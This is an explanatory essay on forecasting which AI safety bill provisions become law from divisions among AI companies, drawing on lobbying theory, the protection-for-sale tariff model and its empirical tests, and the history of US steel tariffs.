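# Forecasting AI safety law from divisions within industry

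## What is being forecast, and how industry divisions could matter

An AI safety bill is a proposed law that places duties on the companies that build or sell powerful AI systems, to prevent large accidents and misuse. A typical bill would make a developer publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to a government office, hire outside auditors and answer in court for failures. Most of the burden falls on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Legislators identify these companies by computing power, revenue or both. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, reports that US state legislators introduced over 1,500 AI-related bills within a year. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a tracker that lists more than 150 federal ones from the Congress of 2023–2024. Most bills never become law, and legislators often change the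 ones that do before passing them.

AI companies disagree about these bills, often loudly. Economists have spent decades modelling how competing interest groups shape law, often with tariffs in mind. Their models give some reason to think that a split among companies helps predict which rules pass, though their predictions differ.

### Two probabilities

A forecaster has to estimate whether the bill will become law at all. Separately, there is the question of whether a given provision (a single rule within the bill, such as the duty to hire auditors) will be in the final text if the bill does pass. The chance that the provision becomes law in that bill is the product of the two:

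P(provision becomes law) = P(bill passes) × P(provision in final text, given that the bill passes)

The condition at the end matters because sponsors trade provisions for votes. Suppose the sponsors are equally likely to keep or drop an audit duty, and the bill has a 10% chance of passing with the duty and a 30% chance without it. The bill then passes 20% of the time (half of 10% plus half of 30%), and 5 of those 20 points come from versions with the audit. The audit's chance of being in the text, given passage, is therefore 25%, compared with the 50% that someone following only the drafts would have estimated. Its chance of becoming law is 20% × 25% = 5%.

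So a lobby can try to change either probability. It can try to defeat the bill, or it can offer to stop opposing it if the audit is removed, which lowers the audit's chances and raises the bill's. The product also covers only one bill. A provision dropped this year can return in another bill next year, which needs its own forecast.

### Small groups with large stakes

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of how a handful of companies could have much say over rules that most of the public might favour. Suppose a rule would cost some group $50 million a year, and a $1 million campaign would stop it. If the group is ten equal firms, each stands to lose $5 million, and any one of them would pay for the campaign alone. If the group is a million consumers, each stands to lose $50, and nobody pays. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, a dictionary entry on his own theory, adds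 that large groups do organise when they can reward or punish members one by one, as a union does when it makes membership a condition of the job. Consumers and taxpayers mostly cannot do this. He also says that when one member has far more at stake than the rest, that member pays for the lobbying and the others benefit without paying.

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, applied the argument to politics in 1971 in *The theory of economic regulation*. Voters choose rarely and on everything at once, so it isn't worth their time to learn about a policy that costs each of them a little. His example was US oil import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. He argued that refiners wanted quotas rather than cash because new refiners would have entered the industry to share the cash. From this he drew the general hypothesis that any industry with enough political power will try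 to control the entry of competitors.

Stigler's own evidence concerns a conflict between two industries. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks. Railroads wanted low limits, especially where they hauled freight short distances and could lose business to trucks, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Stigler found that states with more farm trucks, longer rail hauls and better roads allowed heavier trucks. Each additional 100 miles in the average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. The three factors together accounted for half of the variation between states in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Neither side won outright, and the limits varied with how much each had at stake. They also varied with road quality, which Stigler took to reflect the public's worry about damage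 to highways.

His best-known claim, that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under, goes further than this evidence. A retrospective in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming as the first of the article's weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, another economist in the same tradition, later offered a softer version. According to Conversable Economist (2022), Peltzman accepts that a regulation can be good for health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. In his examples, large firms can bear the cost of proving that a drug is safe far better than small innovators can, and the US bank rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit.

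### Raising rivals' costs

A company may therefore welcome a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this pays. They took a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The dominant firm gains if

rise in its own average cost < rise in rivals' marginal cost × S / (S + E)

where E is the elasticity of demand (how readily customers leave when the price goes up) and S is the elasticity of the rivals' supply multiplied by their market share. The right-hand side is simply how far the market price rises if the dominant firm keeps its output constant. Say the rivals hold 40% of the market, their supply elasticity is 1 and the demand elasticity is 0.5. Then the fraction is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and a rule that adds a dollar to rivals' costs pays for the leader as long as its own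 cost rises by less than 44 cents. Where customers can leave easily, the gain shrinks. That is a reason to expect closed-model developers, who keep their models on their own servers, to care about cheap foreign models that a domestic law doesn't reach.

The European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, seems to have worked this way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a study by Frey and Presidente, who found that the law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1% without reducing their sales, and that smaller firms bore more of the burden. Johnson and colleagues found that the market for web-technology vendors grew more concentrated after the law took effect. But EU legislators drafted the GDPR to protect rights, so a rule's uneven effect on firms is poor evidence of who asked for it.

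Companies that profit from a rule rarely have to argue for it themselves. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, had expected to spend his career in government talking regulators out of costly rules, but he found that people in the regulated industries were sometimes afraid he would succeed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he named his explanation after laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they shut down their legal competitors.

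The R Street Institute applies this to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the big developers as the bootleggers. It may be right about the incentives, but the theory needs large developers to back strict rules, and they often haven't. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 over its third-party evaluations and incident reporting, according to *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), a record compiled by the Future of Life Institute, which favors regulation. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. Most of them had a different fear, that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. None of them worked for a developer at the time, so the interviews are evidence of what outsiders expected. Wei and colleagues also point out that companies sometimes accuse others of capturing regulators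 when the accusation suits their own interests.

### Who gains and who loses from a safety bill

An industry segment is a group of firms that a provision affects in the same way. For a typical safety bill, the main ones look roughly like this:

| Segment | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers with closed models | Less risk from a careless competitor; costs that weigh more on smaller rivals | Audit fees, disclosure, liability, slower releases |
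| Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | Public trust in open release, if the models pass | Liability for copies they can't monitor or recall |
| Chip makers | Little | Fewer sales if testing slows the training of models |
| Startups and their investors | An exemption, if the bill has one | Fixed costs; fewer open models to build on |
| Deployers (companies that use AI in their products) | Safety information from the developer | Higher prices; duties that drafters move from developers to them |
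| Auditors and insurers | New customers | Little |

The "careless competitor" entry gives the least cynical reason for a developer to want regulation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares the situation to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, since one AI disaster could devastate the whole sector while each company bears the full cost of its own precautions. A rule that binds every company solves that problem, but a company that wants one for this reason may also welcome the damage to smaller rivals, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

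Real companies fit the table only loosely. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that within two weeks in July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia made the case for open models, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing. The table would suggest these positions. But OpenAI sided with Nvidia on open weights and against it on Chinese open models. Huang had rallied OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft to sign a letter supporting open weights, and Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI and Anthropic warned about Chinese open models while Huang praised them.

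Frontier developers also disagree with each other. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to shield frontier developers from liability for certain catastrophes, including ones that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, and that Anthropic opposed it. On some questions the industry is hardly divided. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* lists OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm a16z as asking for preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law. An industry therefore counts as divided on a provision only when organised segments publicly or demonstrably take opposite sides on it.

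Campaign money is a rough guide to who has organised. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs (US campaign groups that can raise unlimited sums) at $72.3 million by early November 2026, with $27.9 million from a side whose backers include a16z's founders and OpenAI's president, and $44.4 million from safety and populist groups. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of the a16z and OpenAI side as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Neither total is much help in forecasting a single provision, because the money goes to races between candidates, and the safety and populist total includes money from outside industry.

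### What a $2 million audit does

If an outside audit costs $2 million a year whatever the developer's size, it takes 0.02% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue and 2% at a company with $100 million. The fee doesn't grow with output, so it doesn't change marginal cost and the formula above doesn't directly apply. It works instead through another channel that Salop and Scheffman describe, in which higher average costs push some small firms out of the market and discourage others from entering. Without an exemption, one would expect the large company to accept the requirement, or even support it, and the small one to oppose it.

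A revenue threshold of $500 million would change which companies oppose the audit duty without changing the duty itself. The $100 million company would pay nothing and have little reason to object. A $450 million company growing at 20% a year might still object, since it would cross the threshold next year and pay about 0.37% of its revenue. The large developer would be worse off than without the threshold because it would pay the same fee but no longer gain an advantage over its smallest rivals.

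It isn't obvious that exempting small firms helps the bill. On Olson's reasoning, the exemption removes many firms that would have had trouble organising and leaves a few that can organise easily. The sponsors mainly gain an answer to one argument against the bill. During the fight over SB 1047, Fortune (2024) quoted a16z's warning that the bill would chill "the small business entrepreneurship that makes California what it is today", and an exemption for small firms answers that directly. Small firms also tend to do better in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%.

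### Four predictions and a way to score them

The theories give four rival predictions about a provision on which organised segments disagree.

| Prediction | What should happen | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger-lobby | The side with more at stake and better organisation gets its way | The weaker side gets the text it asked for |
| Cancelling-lobbies | Opposed lobbies offset each other, and the outcome moves toward what officials or voters want | Two well-organised sides clash, and the text ends up far from what officials and voters wanted |
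| Deadlock | One well-organised opponent is enough to keep existing law in place | The provision becomes binding law over such an opponent |
| Existing-practice | The provision survives if the largest firms already do what it requires | Legislators drop a duty the largest firms already meet, or keep one they don't |

The cancelling-lobbies prediction is formally based on the protection-for-sale model, Grossman and Helpman's 1994 account of how governments set tariffs. One source for the deadlock prediction is Stigler's study of occupational licences. He argued that an organised group of opponents can "weaken, delay, or prevent" a law, and found that veterinarians got licensing later in states with many livestock farmers, who were their customers. He admitted that his statistics were weak, and over half of the coefficients in the state-by-state comparisons weren't significant. The existing-practice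 prediction follows from Salop and Scheffman's remark that a mandatory standard can be almost free for the dominant firm. Deadlock leaves existing law in place, which means no new audit duty but also no preemption of state laws.

Scoring a provision means comparing the bill's first text with its final one. The provision counts as kept if the duty, the firms it covers and the penalties are substantially the same or stricter. It counts as weakened if a duty remains but covers fewer firms, carries smaller penalties, starts much later or becomes voluntary, and as dropped if it is gone. Each of the four predictions is then marked right, wrong or inapplicable. When a provision is weakened, more than one prediction may be tested. If one side requested the changes, that side won, which bears on the stronger-lobby prediction. If a binding duty remains, the deadlock prediction was wrong. If what remains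 matches what the largest firms already do, the existing-practice prediction was right. When a bill dies, there is no final law to compare, but its last public text still shows what the sponsors had already conceded.

Forecasters have to record the inputs before they know the outcome. A forecaster who decides which lobby was stronger after seeing who won will always find that the stronger lobby won. It also helps to look for provisions on which the predictions differ. If large, well-organised firms oppose a duty that none of them currently meets, and its supporters are weak, three of the four predictions are that it will fail, so its failure would hardly distinguish between them. A duty that the largest firms already meet but organised investors oppose is much more useful.

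Companies' stated positions are the weakest input to a forecast because they may be bargaining moves. A company that could accept an audit requirement three years from now has good reason to oppose the audit outright today, and a company that expects a bill to die risks little by supporting it. Trade associations make it harder to tell what each company wants. The Future of Life Institute's record lists Meta as opposing New York's RAISE Act, a safety bill for frontier developers, through affiliated groups, including Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Anthropic belongs to TechNet, which suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier model development, but that doesn't establish that Anthropic wanted one. Letters that request specific amendments are a better guide than general statements because they show what a company would accept. A position that a company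 took before the first amendments is also more reliable than one it announced once the votes were certain.

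## US tariffs in 1983 and the protection-for-sale model

The cancelling-lobbies prediction comes from a theory about tariffs, which are taxes on imports. A tariff raises the price of a product at home, so domestic producers gain and buyers lose. Buyers normally lose more than producers and the treasury gain, because people give up imports that were worth more to them than they cost. The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman tried to explain why governments impose tariffs anyway. *Protection For Sale*, their 1992 working paper that became a 1994 article, treats tariffs as something that lobbies buy from politicians who also care about voters.

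### How lobbies bid

Each industry in the model combines ordinary labour with an asset that has no use elsewhere, such as a steel mill. The owners of that asset gain when the price of their product rises. Owners in some industries have formed a lobby, and the model takes as given which ones.

The lobbies move first. Each one hands the government a contribution schedule, a kind of price list that names a payment for every possible set of tariffs. The government then chooses the tariffs that maximise

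C + a × W

where C is the total of contributions, W is the welfare of the whole population (lobby members included) and a is the weight on welfare. If a is 50, the government will accept a $1 loss to the public only in return for at least $50 in contributions.

*Is Protection Really for Sale?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2008), a survey of this literature, starts from the tariffs the government would choose if a given lobby didn't exist. Those tariffs give the government some value of C + aW. The lobby wants different tariffs, which would leave the government worse off, so it has to pay enough to make up the difference. It therefore asks for the tariffs at which its own gain minus this payment is largest.

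That doesn't determine every offer a lobby makes. A lobby can offer almost any amount for the outcomes it doesn't want, but those unused offers affect how the other lobbies bid, so the game has a great many possible equilibria. Grossman and Helpman narrow these to one by assuming that each lobby's offers rise and fall dollar for dollar with its own gains. Imai and colleagues point out that it isn't clear why lobbies would do this in a game played only once, but the assumption makes the model very easy to solve. A government that collects such offers behaves as if it were maximising a times everyone's welfare plus the welfare of lobby members. A lobby member's dollar therefore counts a + 1 and anyone else's counts a, or 51 against 50 when a = 50.

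### The tariff formula

Suppose the government raises the price of one product by a cent. Buyers pay a cent more on every unit. On imported units the treasury gets the cent and hands it back to the public. On domestic units the cent goes to the producers. The country as a whole loses only through the imports that people stop buying. Lobby members as a group may still come out ahead, because the owners in an organised industry collect the whole transfer while lobby members make up only a fraction of the buyers who pay for it. The government raises the price until the extra weight on that gain just balances the loss from forgone imports. The result is

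t / (1 + t) = [(I − α) / (a + α)] × (z / e)

Here t is the tariff as a fraction of the world price. I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the share of the population that belongs to some lobby. The variable z is the ratio of domestic output to imports. When z is high, producers gain a lot from a higher price and the country has few imports to lose. The import elasticity, e, is how sharply imports fall when their price rises, so a high e makes a tariff more wasteful and keeps it low.

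With a = 50, α = 0.3, z = 5 and e = 1.5, the right-hand side for an organised industry is (0.7 / 50.3) × 3.33, or about 0.046, which gives a tariff of about 4.9%. For an unorganised industry it is (−0.3 / 50.3) × 3.33, or about −0.020, which gives an import subsidy of about 1.9%. The subsidy arises because lobby members also buy the product and want a lower price. The tariff is sensitive to a, and with a = 10 the organised industry would get about 29%.

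If every industry organises and every citizen belongs to a lobby, then I = 1 everywhere and α = 1, so the first bracket is zero and so are all the tariffs. Steel owners still bid for a higher steel price, but members of all the other lobbies buy steel and bid against it. These bids cancel out because the lobbies together represent the whole country. The cancelling-lobbies prediction is a loose version of this result.

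Opposed lobbies cancel out only if every industry organises and the lobbies together represent everyone who bears the costs. If every industry organises but the owners are still only 30% of the population, each industry gets its 4.9% tariff, and the 70% who belong to no lobby pay for most of it. A dispute between AI developers and their investors may likewise leave out the people whom an accident would hurt, and then nothing in the formula moves the outcome toward what those people want.

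Lobbies also have to pay even when they get no protection. Suppose that α = 1 and that one industry, whose owners are 2% of the population, stops contributing. The formula then gives its product an import subsidy of about 6%, because all the other lobbies want that product to be cheap, so the industry pays to avoid the subsidy. Both sides of a dispute can therefore spend heavily even if the result hardly differs from what officials would have chosen without any lobbying.

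### Goldberg and Maggi's test

The formula predicts that protection rises with z, the ratio of output to imports, among organised industries and falls with z among unorganised ones. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, tested this using 1983 data on 107 US manufacturing industries.

Goldberg and Maggi looked at non-tariff barriers, such as quotas and antidumping duties (extra charges on imports that officials judge unfairly cheap). They didn't use tariffs because governments negotiate those with each other, while the government in the model acts alone. They measured protection as the share of an industry's imports that fell under at least one barrier, which averaged 13% and was zero for 39% of industries. This measure is crude. In the car industry the share was 7%, although Goldberg had estimated elsewhere that the limits on Japanese cars had the effect of a tariff of about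 60%. To allow for this, Goldberg and Maggi re-ran the estimates with protection scaled up two and three times.

Deciding which industries were organised was harder. Every industry in the data gave money to political campaigns, so by that measure all of them had lobbies. Goldberg and Maggi reasoned that firms also give for reasons unrelated to trade, and therefore counted an industry as organised only if its contributions were above a natural gap in the amounts. Toys, musical instruments and leather gloves fell below the gap, while machinery, chemicals and transport equipment were mostly above it.

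Goldberg and Maggi found about half of the predicted pattern. In unorganised industries, protection fell as z rose, with a coefficient of −0.0093 and a standard error of 0.0040. The coefficient for organised industries was higher by 0.0106, a statistically significant difference, but the resulting slope of +0.0013 couldn't be distinguished from zero. Other variables that economists had used to explain trade barriers, such as unionisation and market concentration, added little once the model's own variables were included. Unemployment and the size of the workforce came closest to improving the fit. The model's own variables improved it only modestly. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit, rose from −134.9 with only a constant to −132.04 with the model's two variables, and by a standard test chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 6% of the time.

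The coefficients also give estimates of a and α. In the working paper *Protection for Sale*, Goldberg and Maggi (1997) put the weight on welfare at 50 to 88 times the weight on contributions. The estimates in the published version imply a range of roughly 52 to 70. Goldberg and Maggi called the result surprising and explained it by the openness of the US market. Lobbies want trade barriers, so if barriers are low, the model implies that the government cares a great deal about welfare. They could still reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare.

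### Numbers that are hard to believe

A government with a = 50 would be expensive to lobby. If the industry in the worked example had the only lobby and faced $1 billion of imports a year, its 4.9% tariff would transfer about $240 million a year to domestic producers and cost the country about $1.8 million in forgone imports. The lobby would have to pay the government 50 times that loss, or about $90 million, for one moderate tariff. That is more than all the AI-focused super PACs had spent by early November 2026. Imai and colleagues note in their survey that real contributions are small compared with their effects on profits, so one would expect the government to value contributions highly, but the estimates imply the opposite.

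Kishore Gawande and Usree Bandyopadhyay published a similar test in 2000, using data on 242 US industries. They counted an industry as organised if its contributions followed the pattern they expected of firms lobbying over imports, and they accounted for protection on the materials each industry buys. The coefficients again had the signs the model predicts. But according to the survey, the estimates imply that *a* is 3,175 and that 98% of the population belongs to a lobby, although only about 68% of industries in the data counted as organised. Goldberg and Maggi estimated lobby membership at 84% to 88%, with a confidence interval in one version of 41% to an impossible 126%.

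Membership here means owning part of an organised industry's specialised assets, and it seems implausible that nearly everyone does. The estimate of α is the ratio of the two coefficients' magnitudes, and it is close to 1 because the coefficients were almost equal and opposite. Both were also close to zero, which makes the estimate of a so large.

Other economists have kept the model but changed how they measure its inputs. Mitra, Thomakos and Ulubasoglu treated every industry as organised and got lower, more realistic weights on welfare. Kee, Olarreaga and Silva used data on contributions directly, whereas earlier studies had used the data only to classify industries as organised or not. They looked at foreign lobbying for duty-free access to the US market and concluded that the government valued contributions about five times as much as welfare, which corresponds to a = 0.2. Estimates of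 a therefore range from 0.2 to 3,175.

### Import surges without any selling

One possible reason is that the government was not selling protection. *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna 2006) builds an artificial economy in which the government doesn't weigh money against welfare. Instead, it imposes a quota when imports of a product exceed a fixed level, but only if the industry is organised, since only organised industries manage to file the paperwork. Lobbies form at random and pay nothing.

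Imai and colleagues set the parameters so that the artificial industries resembled the real ones in how many had lobbies, how many were protected and how much they imported. They then ran the standard regressions on the artificial data. Using Goldberg and Maggi's method with 200 industries, they got coefficients of −0.007 and +0.011, close to the published −0.0093 and +0.0106. These implied a weight on welfare of 88, although the artificial economy had no such weight.

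| Data | Weight on welfare (a) | Share of people in lobbies (α) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Goldberg and Maggi | 70 | 0.88 |
| United States, Gawande and Bandyopadhyay | 3,175 | 0.98 |
| Turkey | 85 | 0.68 |
| Australia | 41 | 0.88 |
| Artificial economy with import surges | 88 | 0.65 |

When imports surge, z falls and the quota starts to bind. Protection therefore coincides with a low z, which makes the first coefficient negative. Only organised industries get quotas, so the coefficient that distinguishes them is positive.

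Goldberg and Maggi recognised part of this difficulty, writing that they weren't strictly testing the protection-for-sale model because they had no well-specified alternative to compare it with. The surge model is one such alternative, and there is some evidence that it fits better. Under protection for sale, the most protected industries among those with a similar z/e should mostly be the organised ones, so protection should rise with z/e among the most protected industries. In Gawande and Bandyopadhyay's data, the slope was about zero among weakly protected industries and negative among strongly protected ones. Imai and colleagues, in a 2008 version of their paper, found much the same in the surge data, and the signs didn't change when they varied the parameters by 20%.

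Ederington and Minier (2008), in *Reconsidering the empirical evidence on the Grossman-Helpman model of endogenous protection*, pointed out that the formula predicts an import subsidy for an unorganised industry, yet in the data such industries generally have protective barriers. Researchers had dealt with this by adding an error term or a constant to the equation to represent other political influences. Ederington and Minier put those influences into the government's objective instead, where they belong if officials act on them, and the predicted difference in slope between organised and unorganised industries disappeared. *Selling ‘Protection for Sale’* goes further and calls the wider theory of trade policy to which the model belongs "dramatically inconsistent with reality".

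Lobbying may still work, because in the surge model, too, only organised industries get help. The finding that organised industries do better still holds, but the estimates of how much officials value contributions are not reliable, so a forecaster shouldn't take a value of *a* from this literature.

### Working backwards from the tariffs of 2017

Adão, Becko and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Trade Not Free?*, assumed only that the government had already made every tariff change that would help some Americans without hurting others. This doesn't require a model of how lobbying works. They first estimated how more imports of each product would affect the earnings of people in each sector and state, and checked these estimates against what happened to workers in the US-China trade war. They then inferred from the 2017 tariffs how much weight the government must have put on each group. A high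 tariff on a product suggests a high weight on the people whom imports of it would hurt.

Redistribution of this kind accounted for 32% of the variation in US tariffs, nearly all of it from differences between sectors rather than states. Workers in clothing, vehicles and metals had a weight 138% above the US average. In the protection-for-sale model, a gap that wide would require *a* to be below 1. Whether a sector had a lobby explained about a fifth of the variation in weights. Living in a swing state made little difference.

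These estimates depend on the assumption that tariffs favouring a group don't also happen to correct an unrelated problem, such as pollution. They also describe only one point in time, and Adão and colleagues say their method can't predict how the weights would change under, for example, new limits on campaign money. The method still provides better evidence on lobbying than the earlier tests, because it doesn't build the conclusion into the equation. By these estimates, lobbying does influence who gets protection, but most of the variation has other causes.

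### From tariffs to safety provisions

A tariff can be 4.9% or 5.1%, while an audit duty is either in the bill or not. The government's objective in the model works for a yes-or-no choice as well. Let D be what a duty would cost its organised opponents, S what its organised supporters would gain, and B the net benefit to people who belong to no lobby. Since a lobby's dollar counts a + 1 and everyone else's counts a, the government adopts the duty if

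B > (1 + 1/a) × (D − S)

If supporters and opponents have equal stakes, the right-hand side is zero and any public benefit is enough, which is the cancelling-lobbies prediction for a single provision. If the duty has no organised supporters, the public benefit has to exceed the opponents' whole loss by some margin, and the result is closer to the stronger-lobby prediction. If the largest firms already do what the duty requires, D is small and the provision passes easily, as in the existing-practice prediction.

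How much the lobbies matter then depends on the value of a, which economists can't agree on. If a = 70, the public benefit has to exceed the lobbies' net loss by only 1.4%, so lobbying changes almost nothing. If a = 0.2, the public benefit has to be six times the lobbies' net loss.

Near the threshold, a small change in stakes can also reverse a yes-or-no choice. Suppose that a = 1, opponents would lose $40 million, the public would gain $15 million and organised supporters would gain $30 million. The duty fails because the public benefit would have to exceed $20 million. If the supporters' stake rises to $35 million, the required public benefit drops to $10 million and the duty passes. In the tariff model, a shift of that size would only have moved the rate a little. Small errors in measuring the two sides can therefore reverse a forecast when the sides are closely matched, as they are in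 a divided industry.

Many parts of a safety bill do vary by degree, though, such as fines, deadlines and the revenue threshold above which the law covers a company. These are the closest equivalents of a tariff rate, so a bargain between lobbies would probably show up there first, weakening a requirement without removing it.

The opponents differ too. A tariff protects one industry, and in the basic model other people oppose it only as consumers. The model leaves out companies that use the protected product as an input, which have much stronger reasons to object. A single audit duty can bind closed-model developers, open-weight developers and deployers at once, and affect each differently. The formula does not cover two companies in the same business lobbying against each other over the same rule. Bombardini adapted the model so that each firm decides whether to lobby, which is closer to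 the AI case, but lobbying still determines a level of protection for the whole sector.

The model also has a single decision-maker and gives existing law no role. Without lobbying, the government would set tariffs to zero, whatever they had been the year before. In a real legislature, a committee, a chamber or a governor can block changes to existing law. The deadlock prediction therefore has no basis in this model, and evidence of deadlock would count against applying the model to legislation at all.

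A government can usually help an industry in more than one way, which changes what the model predicts about tariffs. When Ederington and Minier let the government use production subsidies as well, the model predicted no tariffs, because a subsidy helps producers without raising prices for buyers. Rodrik had already complained, in *What Does the Political Economy Literature on Trade Policy (Not) Tell Us*, that the models don't explain why governments choose trade policy over more direct ways of handing out money. AI companies also want things besides a weaker safety bill: power for data centres, government contracts, preemption of state laws. A company that stops opposing an audit requirement may have received something else it wanted in another bill, in which case a forecaster who looks only at the audit requirement would wrongly count this as a defeat for the company.

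Companies may not get their influence over policy from contributions. Imai and colleagues cite work by Stephen Ansolabehere and others, who argue that campaign money mostly doesn't buy policy but may buy access to politicians. In AI policy, companies also have technical knowledge that officials lack, and the benefit of a safety rule is much harder to estimate than the cost of a tariff. Officials have to guess B for an audit duty, and the companies are among those who help them guess.

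The surge model suggests that a law passed after a frightening incident, but drafted in advance by organised groups, would look in the record much like a law those groups had bought. A forecaster who accepts the first explanation would expect the next bill to follow another incident, while one who accepts the second would look at the number of lobbyists. To tell the two apart, a forecaster needs to record the date of each incident and each lobby's position over time, then check whether provisions changed in response to the news or to shifts in lobbying.

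## Steel tariffs: makers of steel against users of steel

Companies that use steel as an input, such as carmakers, builders and makers of cans, machines and screws, buy nearly all of it. The basic protection-for-sale model leaves out companies that buy the protected product as an input.

The US government has imposed broad steel tariffs twice this century, in 2002 and 2018, and the second set is still in force at twice the original rate. Both times the president acted under powers Congress had granted decades earlier, so no bill had to pass. The president's order is the closest equivalent to a bill's original text, and it can be compared with what steel users obtained later.

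### The tariffs of 2002

By early 2002, about thirty American steel companies had gone bankrupt in the previous few years. The surviving steelmakers and the United Steelworkers union asked for tariffs of 40% for four years. The Consuming Industries Trade Action Coalition, an alliance of manufacturers that use steel, replied that expensive steel would destroy more jobs in its members' factories than it would save in the mills. In March, George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% for three years under a safeguard law that allows temporary protection against surging imports.

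From the start, the order exempted Canada, Mexico and most developing countries. Steelmakers disagreed about a tariff on slabs, the thick blocks that mills roll into sheet. Companies with their own blast furnaces wanted one, and companies that rolled imported slabs didn't. Bush let in 5.4 million tons of slab in the first year before any tariff applied. Steel users then asked for exclusions product by product, and the administration granted about a thousand.

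Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003, more than a year early. Steel users had campaigned for this, but strong pressure from abroad also helped. The World Trade Organization had ruled against the tariffs a month before, and the European Union was about to put duties on $2.2 billion of American exports, choosing products from states that mattered in the 2004 election. Without that threat, the users might well have won nothing beyond the exclusions they already had.

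### The tariffs of 2018 and who escaped them

In March 2018 Donald Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Unlike the safeguard law, Section 232 sets no time limit. The heads of Nucor and US Steel, two of the largest American steelmakers, were at the White House when he announced his plan, and the Steelworkers supported it. Carmakers and metal-stamping firms opposed it, as did brewers, who need aluminium for cans. Steel users later formed the Coalition of American Metal Manufacturers and Users to seek repeal of the tariffs.

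Steel users got an exclusion process instead. An American company could ask the Commerce Department to exempt a product if domestic mills didn't make enough of it or make it well enough, and steelmakers could object. This looks like a compromise that does steelmakers little harm, since a mill loses no sales when a customer imports something the mill can't supply.

Steel makers and users often disagreed about what the mills could supply. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that the department had approved about two-thirds of requests, most of them late. Each request covered one company and one size and grade of metal, so a single firm could file hundreds, and the approval rate is a poor guide to how much steel was exempt from the tariff. The New York Times reported in August 2018 that objections from Nucor and US Steel had so far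 succeeded every time. In 2019 the department's inspector general criticised officials for undocumented contacts with interested companies, which created an appearance of improper influence.

The best statistical evidence on favouritism comes from the tariffs on Chinese goods, which had a separate exclusion process. Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas, in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, studied about 7,000 requests, of which officials approved roughly one in seven. Firms that had given more to Republican politicians were more likely to succeed, while those that had given more to Democrats were less likely. If donors had succeeded only because they had better lawyers, donations to either party should have been associated with success. This is fairly good evidence that political connections affected who got an exemption, though the officials who handled steel requests may have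 behaved differently.

Some steel users also got protection. In 2020 Trump extended the metal tariffs to certain imported goods made of steel or aluminium, such as nails and stamped parts for car bumpers. American nail makers still paid more for wire, but imported nails now carried a tariff too.

### From exclusions to inclusions

Trump closed the exclusion process in February 2025. In May the Commerce Department opened the reverse procedure, in which American producers could ask it to extend the tariffs to "derivative" products, meaning goods made from the metals. Trump raised the steel rate to 50% in June. In August the department added 407 tariff codes at once, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn. The steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs had asked for tariffs on car parts. Tesla had unsuccessfully asked the department to exempt steel for electric motors, saying American mills couldn't supply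 it.

In April 2026, the president changed the tariffs with a proclamation, *Strengthening Actions Taken to Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*, which cited the Commerce Secretary's view that American mills would run at lower capacity without tariffs. The tariff on a derivative product had applied only to the value of its metal, and the proclamation applied it to the value of the whole product. According to *U.S. Adjusts Section 232 Tariffs on Aluminum, Steel and Copper*, a summary by the customs broker GHY, the new rates are 50% for metal articles, 25% for goods made largely of metal, and 15% through 2027 for industrial and electrical grid equipment. Goods with 15% metal or less are exempt. White & Case's *United States modifies steel, aluminum, and copper Section 232 tariffs* reports that the proclamation removed hundreds of products from coverage and added a few dozen.

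Suppose an imported machine is worth $10,000 and contains $2,000 of steel. Before April, the metal tariff on it was 50% of the steel's value, or $1,000. The tariff is now $2,500 if the machine falls into the 25% group and $1,500 if it counts as grid equipment. American companies that make such machines gain from the change, and American companies that import them lose. So the order isn't simply a win for makers of steel or for users of it.

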